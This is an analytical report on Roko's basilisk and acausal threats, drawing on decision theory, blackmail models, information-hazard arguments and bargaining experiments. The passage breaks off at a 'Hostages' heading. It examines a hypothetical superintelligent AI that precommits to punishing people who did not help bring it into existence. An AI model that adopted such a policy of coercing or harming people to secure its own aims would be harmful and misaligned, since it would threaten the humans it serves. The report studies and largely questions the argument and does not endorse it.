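# Does Knowing About an Acausal Threat Make You a Target?

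## The question and where it came from

An acausal threat reaches its target through the target's own reasoning about the threatener, with no message or other causal contact. The idea grew out of work on agents that can predict each other in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. If one agent can work out that another would harm it for failing to do something, the first seems to have a reason to do that thing, even if the other lives in a distant galaxy or doesn't exist yet. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment from 2010 in which a future artificial intelligence punishes people who knew what was at stake and did too little to help.

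This report asks whether learning about an acausal threat can make you a target. An ordinary blackmailer sends the demand in a letter. An acausal threat reaches its target only through the target's own thinking, so people appear to be out of its reach until they think of it, and hearing it explained appears to leave them worse off.

### Threats, targets and exposure

A threat here is a policy of harming someone unless the target does as demanded, when carrying out the harm would leave the threatener worse off. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A trader announces that she will spend $100 on negative ads about a rival's business unless he pulls out of the local market. She has no other interest in running the ads. If he gives way, she gets the market and keeps her $100. If he refuses and she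 runs the ads, she has wasted $100 and his business is damaged.

The threat is hard to believe because the target knows that carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off, so the threatener would rather not do it when the time comes. Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book on military strategy, distinguishes threats that are persuasive by themselves from threats that someone has to make persuasive. When Churchill promised to fight on the beaches, nobody supposed that he first had to recalculate whether it was the right policy, whereas declaring war on Germany over Poland was a policy decision. For Schelling, the hard threats are the ones that commit a country to an act it might prefer not to take. Acausal threats are hard for the same reason, and the threatener also can't send any signal to show that it means it.

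The target is the agent whose conduct the threatener wants to change. Usually the target is also the one who would get hurt, though a kidnapper harms a hostage to influence someone else. Exposure can mean the chance that someone threatens you, or the chance that someone carries out the harm. These can move in opposite directions. A person who is known to pay every time may attract many threats and never have one carried out, so it matters which one an argument is about.

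### Choosing when someone can predict you

Whether a threat can work without contact depends on how a rational agent acts when another agent can predict it, and decision theorists disagree about that. The usual way to bring out the disagreement is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without being able to make a binding deal. These payoffs come from LessWrong, the community blog where much of the debate took place:

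| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | $10 each | You get $0, the other gets $15 |
| **You defect** | You get $15, the other gets $0 | $1 each |

Now let the other player be an exact copy of you, sitting in another room and reasoning exactly as you do.

Under causal decision theory (CDT), you choose the act with the best causal effects. Your choice has no effect on what the copy does in the other room. If the copy cooperates, defecting gets you $15 instead of $10, and if the copy defects, defecting gets you $1 instead of nothing, so you defect. The copy reasons the same way, and you each leave with $1.

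Under evidential decision theory (EDT), you choose the act that would be the best news about the world. You therefore cooperate, because if you learned that you had cooperated, you would know that your copy had too and that you would get $10, rather than the $1 you would expect if you learned that you had defected.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory*. An FDT agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that anyone runs or predicts that procedure. You and your copy run the same procedure, so it outputs either "cooperate" in both rooms or "defect" in both, and you get $9 more if you both cooperate.

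EDT and FDT agree about the copies for different reasons, and the difference matters for threats. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate it with an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people fond of smoking and also gives them cancer. An EDT agent abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because the lesion isn't modelling her decision. She looks for more than correlation, namely what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence, where two systems behave alike because they compute the same function. For example, two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe will both display 7336 for 6288 + 1048, without any signal passing between them. Someone who has built an accurate model of you is linked to you in the same way. If the model is rough, the link is weaker but still exists.

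Updateless choice means following the policy that looked best before you learned the facts of your situation. This changes nothing for the copies, since cooperating also looks best beforehand, but it changes a good deal when someone has already issued a threat. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a case called retro blackmail. A researcher can release a virus that will do $150 million of damage to an AI system, and another $150 million to the researcher, unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher releases the virus only after becoming confident that the AI will pay. Once the virus is loose, a CDT agent sees a choice between losing $100 million and losing $150 million, so it pays. A researcher who has read the agent's source code can predict this and therefore releases the virus. An updateless agent compares policies from an earlier standpoint,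 where refusing looks better because a researcher who foresees a refusal never releases the virus.

Not everyone accepts that this makes refusing rational. Yudkowsky and Soares count resistance to extortion among the advantages of FDT. Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, also began his 2018 critique of their paper with a blackmail case, but used it to illustrate the standard view that in some situations it would be better to be irrational. On that view, refusers do better because they have a useful defect, and their success doesn't show how one should choose. The dispute matters here because an acausal threatener needs a target that reasons in a particular way, and there is no agreed account of how a rational target would reason.

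### A threat from someone who does not exist yet

Research on agents that predict each other began with cooperation. In acausal trade, as LessWrong describes it, two agents each benefit by predicting what the other wants and doing it. They may have no way to communicate and no direct evidence that the other exists, and one may live in the other's future. In an acausal threat, an agent uses the same kind of prediction against another.

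The simplest case comes from LessWrong's account of the basilisk and has two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice lives now, and Bob is a program that will run later. Bob will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she hasn't. Alice has a full copy of Bob's source code and is certain that someone will eventually run it, so she knows today what will happen if she doesn't pay. If that is bad enough, she pays, even though Bob hasn't sent her anything and couldn't have.

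Bob's reason for punishing Alice is harder to explain. By the time he runs, Alice has either left the money or not, and punishing her uses up resources without changing that. If Bob follows CDT, he won't punish her. Alice can see this by reading his code, so she keeps her money and there is no threat. For there to be a threat, Bob has to reason more like an FDT agent. Alice's accurate model of him in effect runs the same procedure he does, so whatever that procedure outputs when she hasn't paid is also what she foresaw when she was deciding. If it outputs "punish", she foresaw punishment and perhaps paid because of it. A policy of punishing can therefore earn Bob something, even though no single act of punishment does.

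The case stipulates perfect knowledge of Bob's code, certainty that Bob will exist, and an Alice who gives in when she sees what she is facing. Even then, LessWrong's editors write only that Bob can "seemingly" blackmail her. Given these assumptions, the blackmail requires Alice to know Bob's source code. Without it, she doesn't know what he wants or what he'll do about it, so she has nothing to respond to and he gains nothing by punishing her. This intuition underlies the worry that knowing about an acausal threat makes someone a target.

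Yudkowsky had put numbers on a similar structure some months before anyone mentioned a basilisk. Armstrong reported the model in March 2010, in *The Blackmail Equation*, after a workshop at the Singularity Institute, the organisation that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A baron and a countess have had an affair. If it comes out, each loses 100 units of utility. If she pays him hush money, 10 units pass from her to him. The baron moves second and can choose in advance how to respond to whatever she does, which gives him four possible tactics. The countess reads his program, takes his tactic as given and does whatever is best for her:

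| Baron's tactic | Countess gets if she pays | Countess gets if she refuses | Her choice | Baron gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal only if she refuses | −10 | −100 | Pays | 10 |
| Never reveal | −10 | 0 | Refuses | 0 |
| Always reveal | −110 | −100 | Refuses | −100 |
| Reveal only if she pays | −110 | 0 | Refuses | 0 |

The baron goes through the rows and picks the top one, blackmail. Exposing his victim would ruin him too, but this doesn't deter him, because she pays and he never has to carry out the threat. Armstrong points out that the baron could add anything to the threat, however horrible, provided he could really commit to it.

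Even in this model, knowing about the threat is only part of what makes the countess a victim. She pays because she can read the baron's program and treats what she reads as a fixed fact she can't influence. Yudkowsky called the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage", which two agents can't both hold over each other. A commitment inside the program would not move her if she couldn't read it. If she could read it but was bound to refuse whatever she found, the baron would get −100 in the top row and would choose something else.

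### Roko's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong contributor with the username Roko put a superintelligence in Bob's place. The post was about existential risks, meaning risks to humanity's survival or long-term future, and the people giving money to reduce them. It considered an AI of the kind proposed by Yudkowsky, LessWrong's founder, which would pursue humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through. Such an AI would want to exist as early as possible, since it could prevent catastrophes. Roko suggested that it might therefore have committed itself in advance to punishing everyone who knew about existential risks and failed to give all their disposable income to reducing them. People who foresaw the punishment would give more, so the AI would arrive sooner.

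Knowledge matters to the argument in two ways. First, Roko thought people who had never paid attention to the problem had nothing to fear. He expected them to enjoy a world of plenty while perhaps half of the donors, the less generous half, suffered. Second, he wrote that anyone who thought about giving more to avoid punishment made the AI "even more likely to want to punish you", a passage preserved in RationalWiki's hostile article *Roko's basilisk*. LessWrong's editors explain that people who had thought about the argument would have a better chance of simulating the AI's source code in their heads, which would put them in Alice's position.

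Roko's argument doesn't establish enough to support that reason. Many people know that existential risks exist. Being aware of the threat only takes having the idea of a punishing AI in mind, however vaguely, and a reader of Roko's post gets that in a minute or two. The post doesn't give the reader the AI's source code. Alice has a model detailed enough to tell whether the threatener would really carry out the threat. Roko's argument moves from knowing about existential risks, to being aware of the threat, to having a model like Alice's, as though each step were small.

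Roko's idea was later called a basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance. David Langford had borrowed the name for a 1988 science fiction story about images that destroy the minds of people who see them. The name seemed to fit Roko's idea because just hearing the idea was supposed to harm people.

Yudkowsky answered quickly and angrily. His comment, much of it in capitals, told Roko not to think in sufficient detail about superintelligences considering whether to blackmail him, since that was "THE ONLY POSSIBLE THING" that gave them a motive to follow through. Many people took this as agreement with Roko, though it set a different threshold for the danger. Roko thought the danger began when a person knew about existential risks and didn't give everything, and grew once they thought about the punishment. Yudkowsky thought it began when a person thought in sufficient detail.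 He doubted that anyone foolish enough to try had that much detail, and wasn't sure he had it himself. He also thought that an agent should obviously take part in every mutually beneficial acausal trade and ignore every attempt at acausal blackmail, though he admitted that nobody had yet proved this formally. He then deleted Roko's post and banned the topic, and in 2014 he explained at more length why he thought the threat fails.

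The first reply contains two independent defences. One is to lack the detailed model. The other is a policy of not giving in, which ought to protect even someone who has the model, because a threatener who can predict a refusal has nothing to gain. If the second defence works, it's unclear why anyone would need the first.

Roko was arguing against Yudkowsky's design for an AI. Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, reconstructs the argument this way: an AI built to pursue CEV would torture people for not donating, therefore nobody should build one. When a commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to raise a mob against the Singularity Institute than money for it, Roko replied, "I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." He wanted the AI to have a different goal, one that ruled out negative incentives for people working to reduce the risks.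 Popular versions usually reverse his argument. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?*, an opinion piece from September 2026, presents the basilisk as an argument that it is wise to work in good faith to bring the AI into existence. Bensinger attributes the reversal to a logical error, since someone who asserts "if P, then Q" may well be arguing against P because Q is intolerable.

Most commenters on LessWrong, where the argument first appeared, rejected it, usually because an AI that already exists would gain nothing by spending resources to punish people for past decisions. This repeats the earlier point about a CDT-following Bob, and it doesn't fully answer Roko, who had assumed an AI that reasons acausally. The evidence about what readers believed is also limited. It comes mainly from LessWrong's own editors and from Bensinger, who were defending the site's reputation, and the ban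 made it hard to collect views at the time. Still, LessWrong's editors note that the outlets reporting widespread belief cited no evidence for it other than the deletion.

### Three questions

The exchange between Roko and Yudkowsky ran together three questions that can have different answers.

Whether acausal threats can work at all is a question about what rational agents do when they can predict each other, and people are only one kind of agent it covers. LessWrong's editors note that nobody has formally shown that any decision theory in FDT's family recommends giving in to blackmail, or under what conditions one would. An answer for humans may not hold for other agents. One commenter on the LessWrong post *worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees that extortion of humans by AIs probably doesn't work, but worries about the time after advanced AI exists, when that argument would no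 longer apply.

If acausal threats can work, does knowing about them make someone more exposed? Alice's case suggests that it does, since Bob can reach her only through what she knows. Retro blackmail suggests otherwise, because the AI may not learn of the researcher until the virus is already running. The AI was attacked because someone else could read in its code that it was disposed to pay, and never having heard of blackmail would not have hidden that disposition.

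Knowing whether awareness of an acausal threat makes someone a target wouldn't settle whether people should avoid the subject. If it does, someone deciding whether to stay ignorant of the idea has generally already met it. If it doesn't, the idea can still frighten people badly, even though it is false.

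## How ignorance protects against ordinary threats

Ignorance can protect a person from a threat, and seeing this doesn't require acausal reasoning. Schelling (1956) made the point about racketeers, kidnappers and tariff negotiators in *An Essay on Bargaining*, and it is hardly controversial in such cases. He also saw two limits to the defence, both of which matter for acausal threats.

### The threat has to reach the target

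Someone who threatens an act he would rather not carry out has to commit himself to it first, perhaps by staking his reputation on it or by handing it to an agent who carries out such threats for a living. He gains from this only if the target gives way, and she won't give way to a threat she hasn't heard of. One of Schelling's examples is a driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop. The other driver has to yield if she realises this, but if she doesn't realise it, he has only made a collision more likely.

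The target can use this by doing the forbidden thing before anyone threatens her, committing herself to doing it, sharing the risk with an insurer, or pretending that she can't understand the threat. But the threatener may see through the pretence. "Best of all may be genuine ignorance, obstinacy, or simple disbelief," Schelling writes, since these are more convincing when they are real. An obstinate person understands the threat and an ignorant one doesn't know it exists, but neither will change what she does because of it, so neither is worth threatening. Yudkowsky's two defences against the basilisk, lacking a detailed model and refusing to give in, closely resemble ignorance and obstinacy.

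A person can also make herself hard to reach. She may know what sort of threat to expect and leave town to avoid hearing it, and this can work even if everyone can see why she left. A racketeer can't sell protection if he never finds his customer at home, and a kidnapper can't expect a ransom if he can't contact the hostage's friends and relatives. Schelling suggests that a law confining all the friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred might make ransom unprofitable, though he admits it may be impractical. The hostage would still know about the threat, but the law would stop the kidnapper from reaching the people he wants to threaten.

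Sometimes a target is protected because she can't act on what she knows. Negotiators discussing tariffs on cheese and cars may know that the other country could punish theirs with a tariff on something else. If their instructions don't allow them to consider other goods, the other side gains nothing by threatening such a tariff.

All of these defences have to be in place before the threatener commits to the threat. The trader from earlier threatens to spend $100 on ads against a rival unless he leaves the local market. If the rival goes to sea for a month before she has done anything, and she knows that he can't receive messages, she has no reason to buy the ads. But if she has already signed a contract under which the ads run unless he withdraws, they run even though he is at sea, his business suffers and she loses $100. The same happens if he sails before she signs but she doesn't believe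 it and signs anyway. This is Schelling's second limit, that both sides lose if ignorance fails to persuade the threatener.

Ignorance can therefore reduce one kind of exposure while increasing the other. If the trader knows her rival is ignorant, she is less likely to threaten him. But if she threatens him anyway, he is more likely to be harmed, because he can't meet a demand he hasn't heard.

### The blackmail target and the blindfolded driver

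The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses two more cases in *Information Hazards* (2011), a catalogue of the ways true information can do harm. The first is ordinary blackmail. A blackmailer has embarrassing information about a woman and could threaten to release it. He can't blackmail her until she knows that he has it, and learning of the threat puts her in his power.

A target who hasn't heard a blackmailer's threat is safe only until he tells her about it. If he discovers that she hasn't heard, he has every reason to tell her, and usually he can, so in ordinary life being unreachable protects her more than merely being uninformed. An acausal threatener can't contact its target, which is why ignorance can seem a much more important protection against acausal threats than against ordinary blackmail.

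Bostrom's second case is the game of chicken. Two drivers, call them Anna and Carl, speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. With some illustrative numbers, and Anna's payoff first in each cell, the game looks like this:

| | Carl swerves | Carl drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna swerves** | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| **Anna drives straight** | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If Carl keeps coming and Anna can see him, she will swerve at the last moment, because −1 is better than −10. Carl knows this, so he has a reason to keep coming, and Anna has the same reason. Let p be the chance that the other driver goes straight. Swerving is worth −p on average, and driving straight is worth (1 − p) − 10p, or 1 − 11p. These are equal when p is 1/10. If both drivers go straight one time in ten, neither can do better by changing, so this is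 an equilibrium. Each driver averages −0.1, and they crash in one game out of a hundred on average.

Now Anna puts on a blindfold where Carl can see it. She can no longer judge the distance between the cars, so she can't reliably swerve in time. Carl does better to swerve if he thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that she will go straight, so he doesn't have to be sure that the blindfold works. He swerves, and Anna gets 1 instead of −0.1. If someone pulled the blindfold off in front of Carl, Anna would lose her advantage. Bostrom uses the term "commitment hazard" for the risk that acquiring some information will weaken someone's ability to make a credible commitment.

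The blindfold works only if Carl sees it. If he doesn't, he still drives straight one time in ten, and Anna, who can no longer swerve, crashes ten times as often as before. It also fails if Carl has blindfolded himself too, because then they crash and each gets −10. Schelling describes the same problem with bargainers who make binding offers by letter. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, and then both are bound to incompatible terms.

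Bostrom's two cases show that ignorance can help someone make a threat as well as protect a target from one. The blackmail target is safe because she doesn't know about the threat. Anna knows everything about the game but arranges not to know one fact, which gets her what she wants and leaves Carl worse off. Her blindfold is close to being a threat, since she has committed herself to a crash that would hurt them both unless he yields.

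### Why free information can hurt a player

A driver could gain by seeing less, but someone deciding alone has no such reason to turn down free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 for agents who maximise expected utility and revise their beliefs by conditioning on what they learn. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and in an article that Hosiasson published in 1931.

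In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow explain the result with a bet on a horse called Red Rum, which wins or loses you a dollar. Suppose you think the horse has an even chance of winning, so the bet is worth nothing on average. Before you decide whether to bet, a tipster offers you a free forecast. You expect him to forecast a win half the time, and you would put the horse's chances at 70% if he did and 30% if he forecast a loss. If you listen, you will bet only when he forecasts a win. The bet is then worth 40 cents on average, and this happens half the time, so listening is worth 20 cents. If you didn't trust the tipster, you would still put the chances at 50% whatever he said, and listening would neither gain nor lose you anything.

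The general proof works in the same way. Write Pr(p) for the chance that you will learn p, and EU(a | p) for the expected utility of act a once you have learned it. Then

Σₚ Pr(p) · maxₐ EU(a | p) ≥ maxₐ Σₚ Pr(p) · EU(a | p)

The left side is the value of looking first and then picking the best act for each thing you might learn, and the right side is the value of picking one act for all of them. The left side can't be smaller, because if you look, you can still do what you would have done without looking.

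Ahmed and Salow stress that Good's proof holds only if making the observation doesn't affect anything that determines whether your act will succeed. Listening to a tip doesn't make Red Rum run slower. But Carl drives differently when he knows that Anna can see him, so the proof doesn't cover her.

Even for a lone agent, the result can be disputed. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with no markings and a single hand that can point in any of 60 directions. You can read it only to within one position, so if the hand is at 53, you learn that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Someone offers you two bets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the position is odd and the other paying a dollar if it is even. If you look when the hand is at 53, two of the three possible positions are even, so you buy the even bet and lose. The same thing happens at every position, so you would do better not to look. The example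 relies on the contested idea that you can have evidence without knowing exactly what evidence you have. The blindfold case doesn't rely on this idea, because Anna would still be worse off if she had perfect eyesight and knew it.

Results about information in games fit this picture. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) explains that when there are several players, a change can leave them all with less information and higher expected payoffs. It contrasts this with a theorem of Blackwell's, usually taken to mean that adding noise to an observation can't help someone who is playing against nature rather than other players.

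Anna is harmed because Carl knows she can see. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objected that the usual examples of harmful information compare two different games, one in which the player is informed and one in which she isn't. Her opponents behave differently because they know which game they are in. Neyman puts both inside one larger game and shows that a player whose information improves while nobody else's changes can't end up worse off at equilibrium. Suppose Anna's blindfold has a small hole and Carl doesn't know about it. He still swerves unless he turns out to be reckless, in which case she can save herself.

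A target who secretly learns of a threat, and uses that knowledge sensibly, shouldn't be worse off for it. The knowledge harms her when the threatener knows, or can work out, that she has it. An accurate enough predictor could work this out, so a target might not be able to keep her knowledge of an acausal threat secret from the threatener.

### Experiments on avoiding information

In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) tested whether people grasp the value of visible ignorance. They had 254 people in Copenhagen play versions of a bargaining game for 15 rounds, with a new partner drawn at random each time. Player A asks for some share of 100 points, and then player B does the same. Each player gets what they asked for if the two demands add up to 100 or less; otherwise, both get nothing.

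When B sees A's demand first, A can ask for 99 points and leave B to choose between one point and none. In the main version of the game, B could decide before A moved not to look at A's demand, and A learned of the decision. A then had no way of forcing B's hand, and an even split was the natural thing for both to ask for. In another version B made the same choice but A didn't find out about it. These are the averages over all the rounds:

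| | A's demand | B's earnings | Both players' earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| **B doesn't look, and A knows** | 49.6 | 46.3 | 92.4 |
| **B looks, and A knows** | 63.3 | 31.2 | 77.1 |
| **B doesn't look, and A isn't told** | 59.9 | 21.4 | 45.2 |
| **B looks, and A isn't told** | 59.9 | 33.7 | 80.3 |

B players who visibly refused to look earned about 15 points more than those who looked. When A didn't know about the choice, B lost about 12 points by refusing to look, because A kept asking for too much and the two players' demands often clashed. This is Schelling's second limit, and both players lost points.

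People took a while to see the advantage. When A could observe the choice, fewer than 40% of B players avoided the information at first, but more than 85% did by the end. When A couldn't observe it, only about 18% avoided it on average. The participants were playing a very simple game, with 15 rounds and a running record of their earnings to learn from. Someone facing a serious threat probably has neither such a simple situation nor repeated chances to learn.

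B also had protection besides ignorance. In theory, a B player who looks at A's demand should end up with one point, but those players averaged 31 when A knew they were looking. In a version where B always saw A's demand, about 70% of B players faced with a demand for 80 asked for more than the remaining 20 points, so neither player got anything. Poulsen and Roos attribute this to a sense of fairness. Whatever the motive, A players had to allow for opponents who would refuse a bad deal even when accepting it would have earned them more points.

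Choosing to be ignorant may look worse to others than just being ignorant. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2011) investigated this in *Strategic Ignorance in Bargaining*, with 592 participants in Cologne who each played a bargaining game once. A proposer offers one of two options. Option A gives her €6 and option B gives her €4. Chance decides whether the responder gets €1 from option A and €5 from option B, or the reverse. He always knows which, and he can reject the offer, which leaves both with nothing. If he rejects option A when it gives him only €1, he gives up that €1 to deny the proposer €6.

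When the experimenters told the proposer which case it was, 11 of 16 responders were willing to accept the bad offer. When they didn't tell her, 15 of 16 were. In another version, the proposer could choose whether to find out, at no charge. 7 of 12 responders accepted the bad offer when she had chosen not to know, compared with 14 of 35 when she had found out. In another version, her attempts to find out failed half the time, so a responder facing an uninformed proposer couldn't tell whether she had wanted to know. In that version, 21 of 31 responders accepted the bad offer from uninformed proposers, compared with 8 of 20 from informed ones.

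All three comparisons favour ignorance, but the groups are small and none of the differences is statistically significant at the 5% level. The responders also had a different motive from Schelling's racketeer. They seem to have forgiven an uninformed proposer because they blamed her less, and at least one of them said so when asked to explain his decisions. A racketeer leaves an unreachable customer alone because threatening him would be unprofitable, and would threaten an ignorant customer if there were a profit in it.

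### Not having the idea at all

Everyone in these experiments knew what they were choosing not to see. A B player who declines to look still knows that A has made a demand, and the blindfolded Anna knows that a car is coming. By contrast, the blackmail target may never have wondered, before the letter arrives, whether anyone has embarrassing information about her. Game theorists call this unawareness, which Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, defines as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information.

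The standard model has a single list of all possible states of the world, and a player's information rules some of them out. A player who can't tell whether a blackmailer has her old letters has both possibilities on her list, and she knows that she doesn't know which is true. An unaware player doesn't even know that there is something she doesn't know. *Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2005) starts from earlier proofs that the standard model can represent unawareness only in trivial forms.

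Their own model replaces the single list with several, some of which describe the world more fully than others. The blackmailer reasons with a list whose states include whether he has the letters. His target reasons with a coarser list that leaves the letters out. He can take into account that she is using the coarser list, but she can't form any view about the fuller one. A later paper, *Unawareness, Beliefs and Games* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2007), adds probabilities to the model, so players can form beliefs about one another and choose strategies while some of them are unaware of things that others have in mind.

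It matters to a threatener whether a target is unaware of a threat or just thinks it very unlikely. Suppose a woman thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that refusing to pay $10 will cost her $100 million. Her expected loss from refusing is $100, so if she simply maximises expected money, she pays. A threatener can try to make up for a low probability by threatening something worse, much as Armstrong's baron could add any horror he liked, though Schelling pointed out that the target may find the threat too awful to be real and ignore it. Threatening something worse has no effect on a target who has never conceived of the threat. She hasn't assigned it any probability, so she will do whatever she would have done anyway.

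Unawareness of a threat is also much easier to lose than the belief that the threat is unlikely. Changing that belief takes evidence, but any mention of the threat makes a person aware of it, including an explanation of why it is nonsense.

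## The argument that unaware agents are not worth targeting

An acausal threatener can't tell anyone about its threat. A LessWrong user who posted the question *Is acausal extortion possible* inferred from this that people are safe until they learn of the idea. Blackmailers, the user wrote, "would have no instrumental incentive to extort unaware individuals", while people who understand acausal extortion become possible targets. The user worried that understanding how such threats work is dangerous in itself, regardless of who makes them or what they demand.

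### The four premises

Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. Carrying out a threat costs the threatener something, and it does so only because a policy of carrying out threats influences people.
2. A threat influences only people who have it in mind.
3. The threatener can tell who has it in mind.
4. A threatener that can leave out the people it can't influence will leave them out.

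It follows that the threatener threatens only people who have the threat in mind, but not that it threatens all of them, because some may be bound to refuse. Getting from "the unaware are safe" to "learning makes you a target" requires the further premise that aware people are worth threatening.

The first premise fits most ordinary threats. *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on when threats are feasible, describes a case in which Alice and Bob each own $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money and cost her $500, and she says she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. If nothing could persuade Bob to pay, making the threat would gain her nothing and risk $500.

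The second premise fits game theorists' account of unawareness. In *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007), each player's picture of the game contains only the moves she is aware of, and she "cannot even contemplate" the rest, as Halpern and Rêgo put it in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*. Unawareness isn't safe in general, since a dishonest company profits from customers who don't know they can complain. But unlike that company, a threatener needs its target to notice the threat.

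Acausal threats need a further argument, because distant agents might influence each other without thinking about it. Oesterheld (2017) proposed in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that agents in parts of the universe that can never interact could still cooperate, since agents who reason alike tend to choose alike. People who work on this idea, now usually called evidential cooperation in large worlds, distinguish the acausal influence you have from the influence you can use. Suppose you give money to charity out of kindness, and people like you in distant places do the same. Your giving is correlated with theirs whether or not you have thought about it. But you can't use the correlation until you think about it, because until then you will do what you would have done anyway. Once you decide on acausal grounds, you no longer reason like people who don't consider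 such things, so your decision mostly influences others who do.

Likewise, if a target has never reasoned about distant agents, the threatener's policy plays no part in how she decides. Her choices may correlate with distant events, but the threatener can't change her choices by adopting a different policy. This is good support for the second premise, though it covers only influence that works through the target's reasoning.

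### A simple model

A small model shows what the premises imply about numbers. It is only an illustration, and the figures are invented.

A threatener might commit in advance to harming everyone it has threatened who doesn't comply. *Generalized Solution Concepts in Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (2007) describes one way to understand such a commitment, in which a player chooses a computer program to play the game for him and then leaves. If he could come back and change the program, he would cancel any punishment that no longer gained him anything.

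The threatener gains g each time someone complies and pays c each time someone doesn't. A share a of the population is aware of the threat. Unaware people never comply, and aware people comply with probability s, which is their susceptibility. If the threatener threatens everyone, a share as of the population complies and the rest don't, so its average gain per person is

asg − (1 − as)c = as(g + c) − c

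This is positive when a is greater than c/(s(g + c)). If the threatener threatens only aware agents, it gains an average of sg − (1 − s)c from each, which is positive when s is greater than c/(g + c).

Let g be 10, c be 1 and s be 0.5. Threatening everyone pays once more than 2/11 of the population, about 18.2%, is aware. Threatening only the aware pays as long as susceptibility is above 1/11, however few they are. In a population of 100, the threatener's expected gains are:

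| Aware people | Threatening everyone | Threatening only the aware |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −45 | 45 |
| 18 | −1 | 81 |
| 19 | 4.5 | 85.5 |
| 40 | 120 | 180 |

When 18 of the hundred people are aware of the threat, nine comply on average. The threatener gains 90 from them and loses 91 by punishing the other 91, for a net loss of 1. If one more person learns of the threat, the expected number of compliers rises to 9.5, so the threatener gains 95 and loses 90.5 by punishing the rest, for a net gain of 4.5. If the threatener can't be selective, one more person learning of the threat therefore exposes all hundred people to it.

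Ignorance has kept the threat away up to this point, but once the threatener threatens everyone, the 81 people who still know nothing about the threat fare worst. None of them complies, so the threatener harms all of them, but only about half of the 19 who are aware.

One person rarely makes this much difference. Going from 10 aware people to 11, or from 40 to 41, doesn't change whether threatening everyone is worthwhile. If the threatener has to estimate the number, one person's learning may not affect its decision even near the threshold. Still, as with herd immunity, ignorance protects people here only while enough others share it.

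The result depends heavily on how much the threatener loses by harming someone compared with what it stands to gain. If c were 0.001 instead of 1, a single aware person among the hundred would make threatening everyone worthwhile. The threatener would expect to gain 5 from her and lose about 0.1 by harming everyone who didn't comply. An agent with vast resources might lose almost nothing by harming people, in which case the first premise gives the unaware very little protection.

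Whether threatening everyone is worthwhile also depends on what people would do without the threat. A doctor who commented on *Blackmail, continued* had occasionally done what a blackmailer demanded because it was also the right medical decision. Suppose everyone in the model had a 30% chance of doing what the threatener wanted anyway, and awareness added 50 percentage points. Threatening everyone would then be worthwhile with 13 aware people instead of 19, because the threatener would have fewer people to punish.

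Selective threats require a much lower chance of payment. With Alice's button, g is $1,000 and c is $500, so she should threaten Bob if she thinks he is more than 1/3 likely to pay. *Factors of extortion scenarios* then gives Bob a button that would destroy $2,000 of her money. If he is certain to use it when she uses hers, carrying out her threat costs her $2,500, so she should threaten him only if she thinks he is more than 5/7 likely to pay. Nobody can retaliate against a threatener in another universe, so targets in many acausal cases lack this protection.

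### Harm done for other reasons

The first premise fails for an agent that harms people out of spite. The user who feared acausal extortion accepted that AIs whose goals directly reward torturing people might exist somewhere. Such an AI gains by hurting people whether or not they comply, so it has no use for a threat. People who have never heard of it are therefore in as much danger as people who have.

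An agent might also punish out of habit. Suppose someone installs a machine that fires on anyone who crosses a line, in a village where everybody knows about it. The machine can't check what people know, so it would also shoot a stranger who crossed the line unaware, even though the owner would gain nothing and might regret it. Similarly, a threatener that developed its policy among well-informed agents could go on to harm uninformed ones. This is more likely if an exception for them is hard to build in, or if the threatener didn't expect to need one.

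Carrying out a threat can also have benefits unrelated to the victim's own behaviour. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the examples of mafia members who gain respect by following through and schoolchildren who gain status by bullying. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Armstrong describes an extorter who has twenty targets and needs to convince them that he is serious. If one of them resists, he can burn down her shop to frighten the other nineteen into paying in full, even if he knows that she will never pay. He may want someone to resist, since otherwise he might get only grudging, partial payments from all twenty.

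If harming a victim who would never give in can still warn others, so can harming a victim who has never heard of the threat. The other shopkeepers only need to see that she didn't pay and that her shop burned down. The threat still influences only people who are aware of it, but the threatener now has a reason to harm someone who isn't.

Armstrong's extorter needs an audience that can see what he does. According to LessWrong's article *Acausal trade*, agents in a truly acausal trade can't count on reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement, because they can't observe each other. The same is true of threats. An AI that doesn't exist yet can't frighten people into changing what they do now by making an example of somebody later, because they won't be there to watch. They could only predict that it would do so. But if they can predict that, they can also predict what it would do to people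 who knew about the threat and refused, and it is hard to see what harming the ignorant would add. So the wish to warn others, which is a strong motive in a protection racket, is probably a weak one in an acausal threat.

### Hostages

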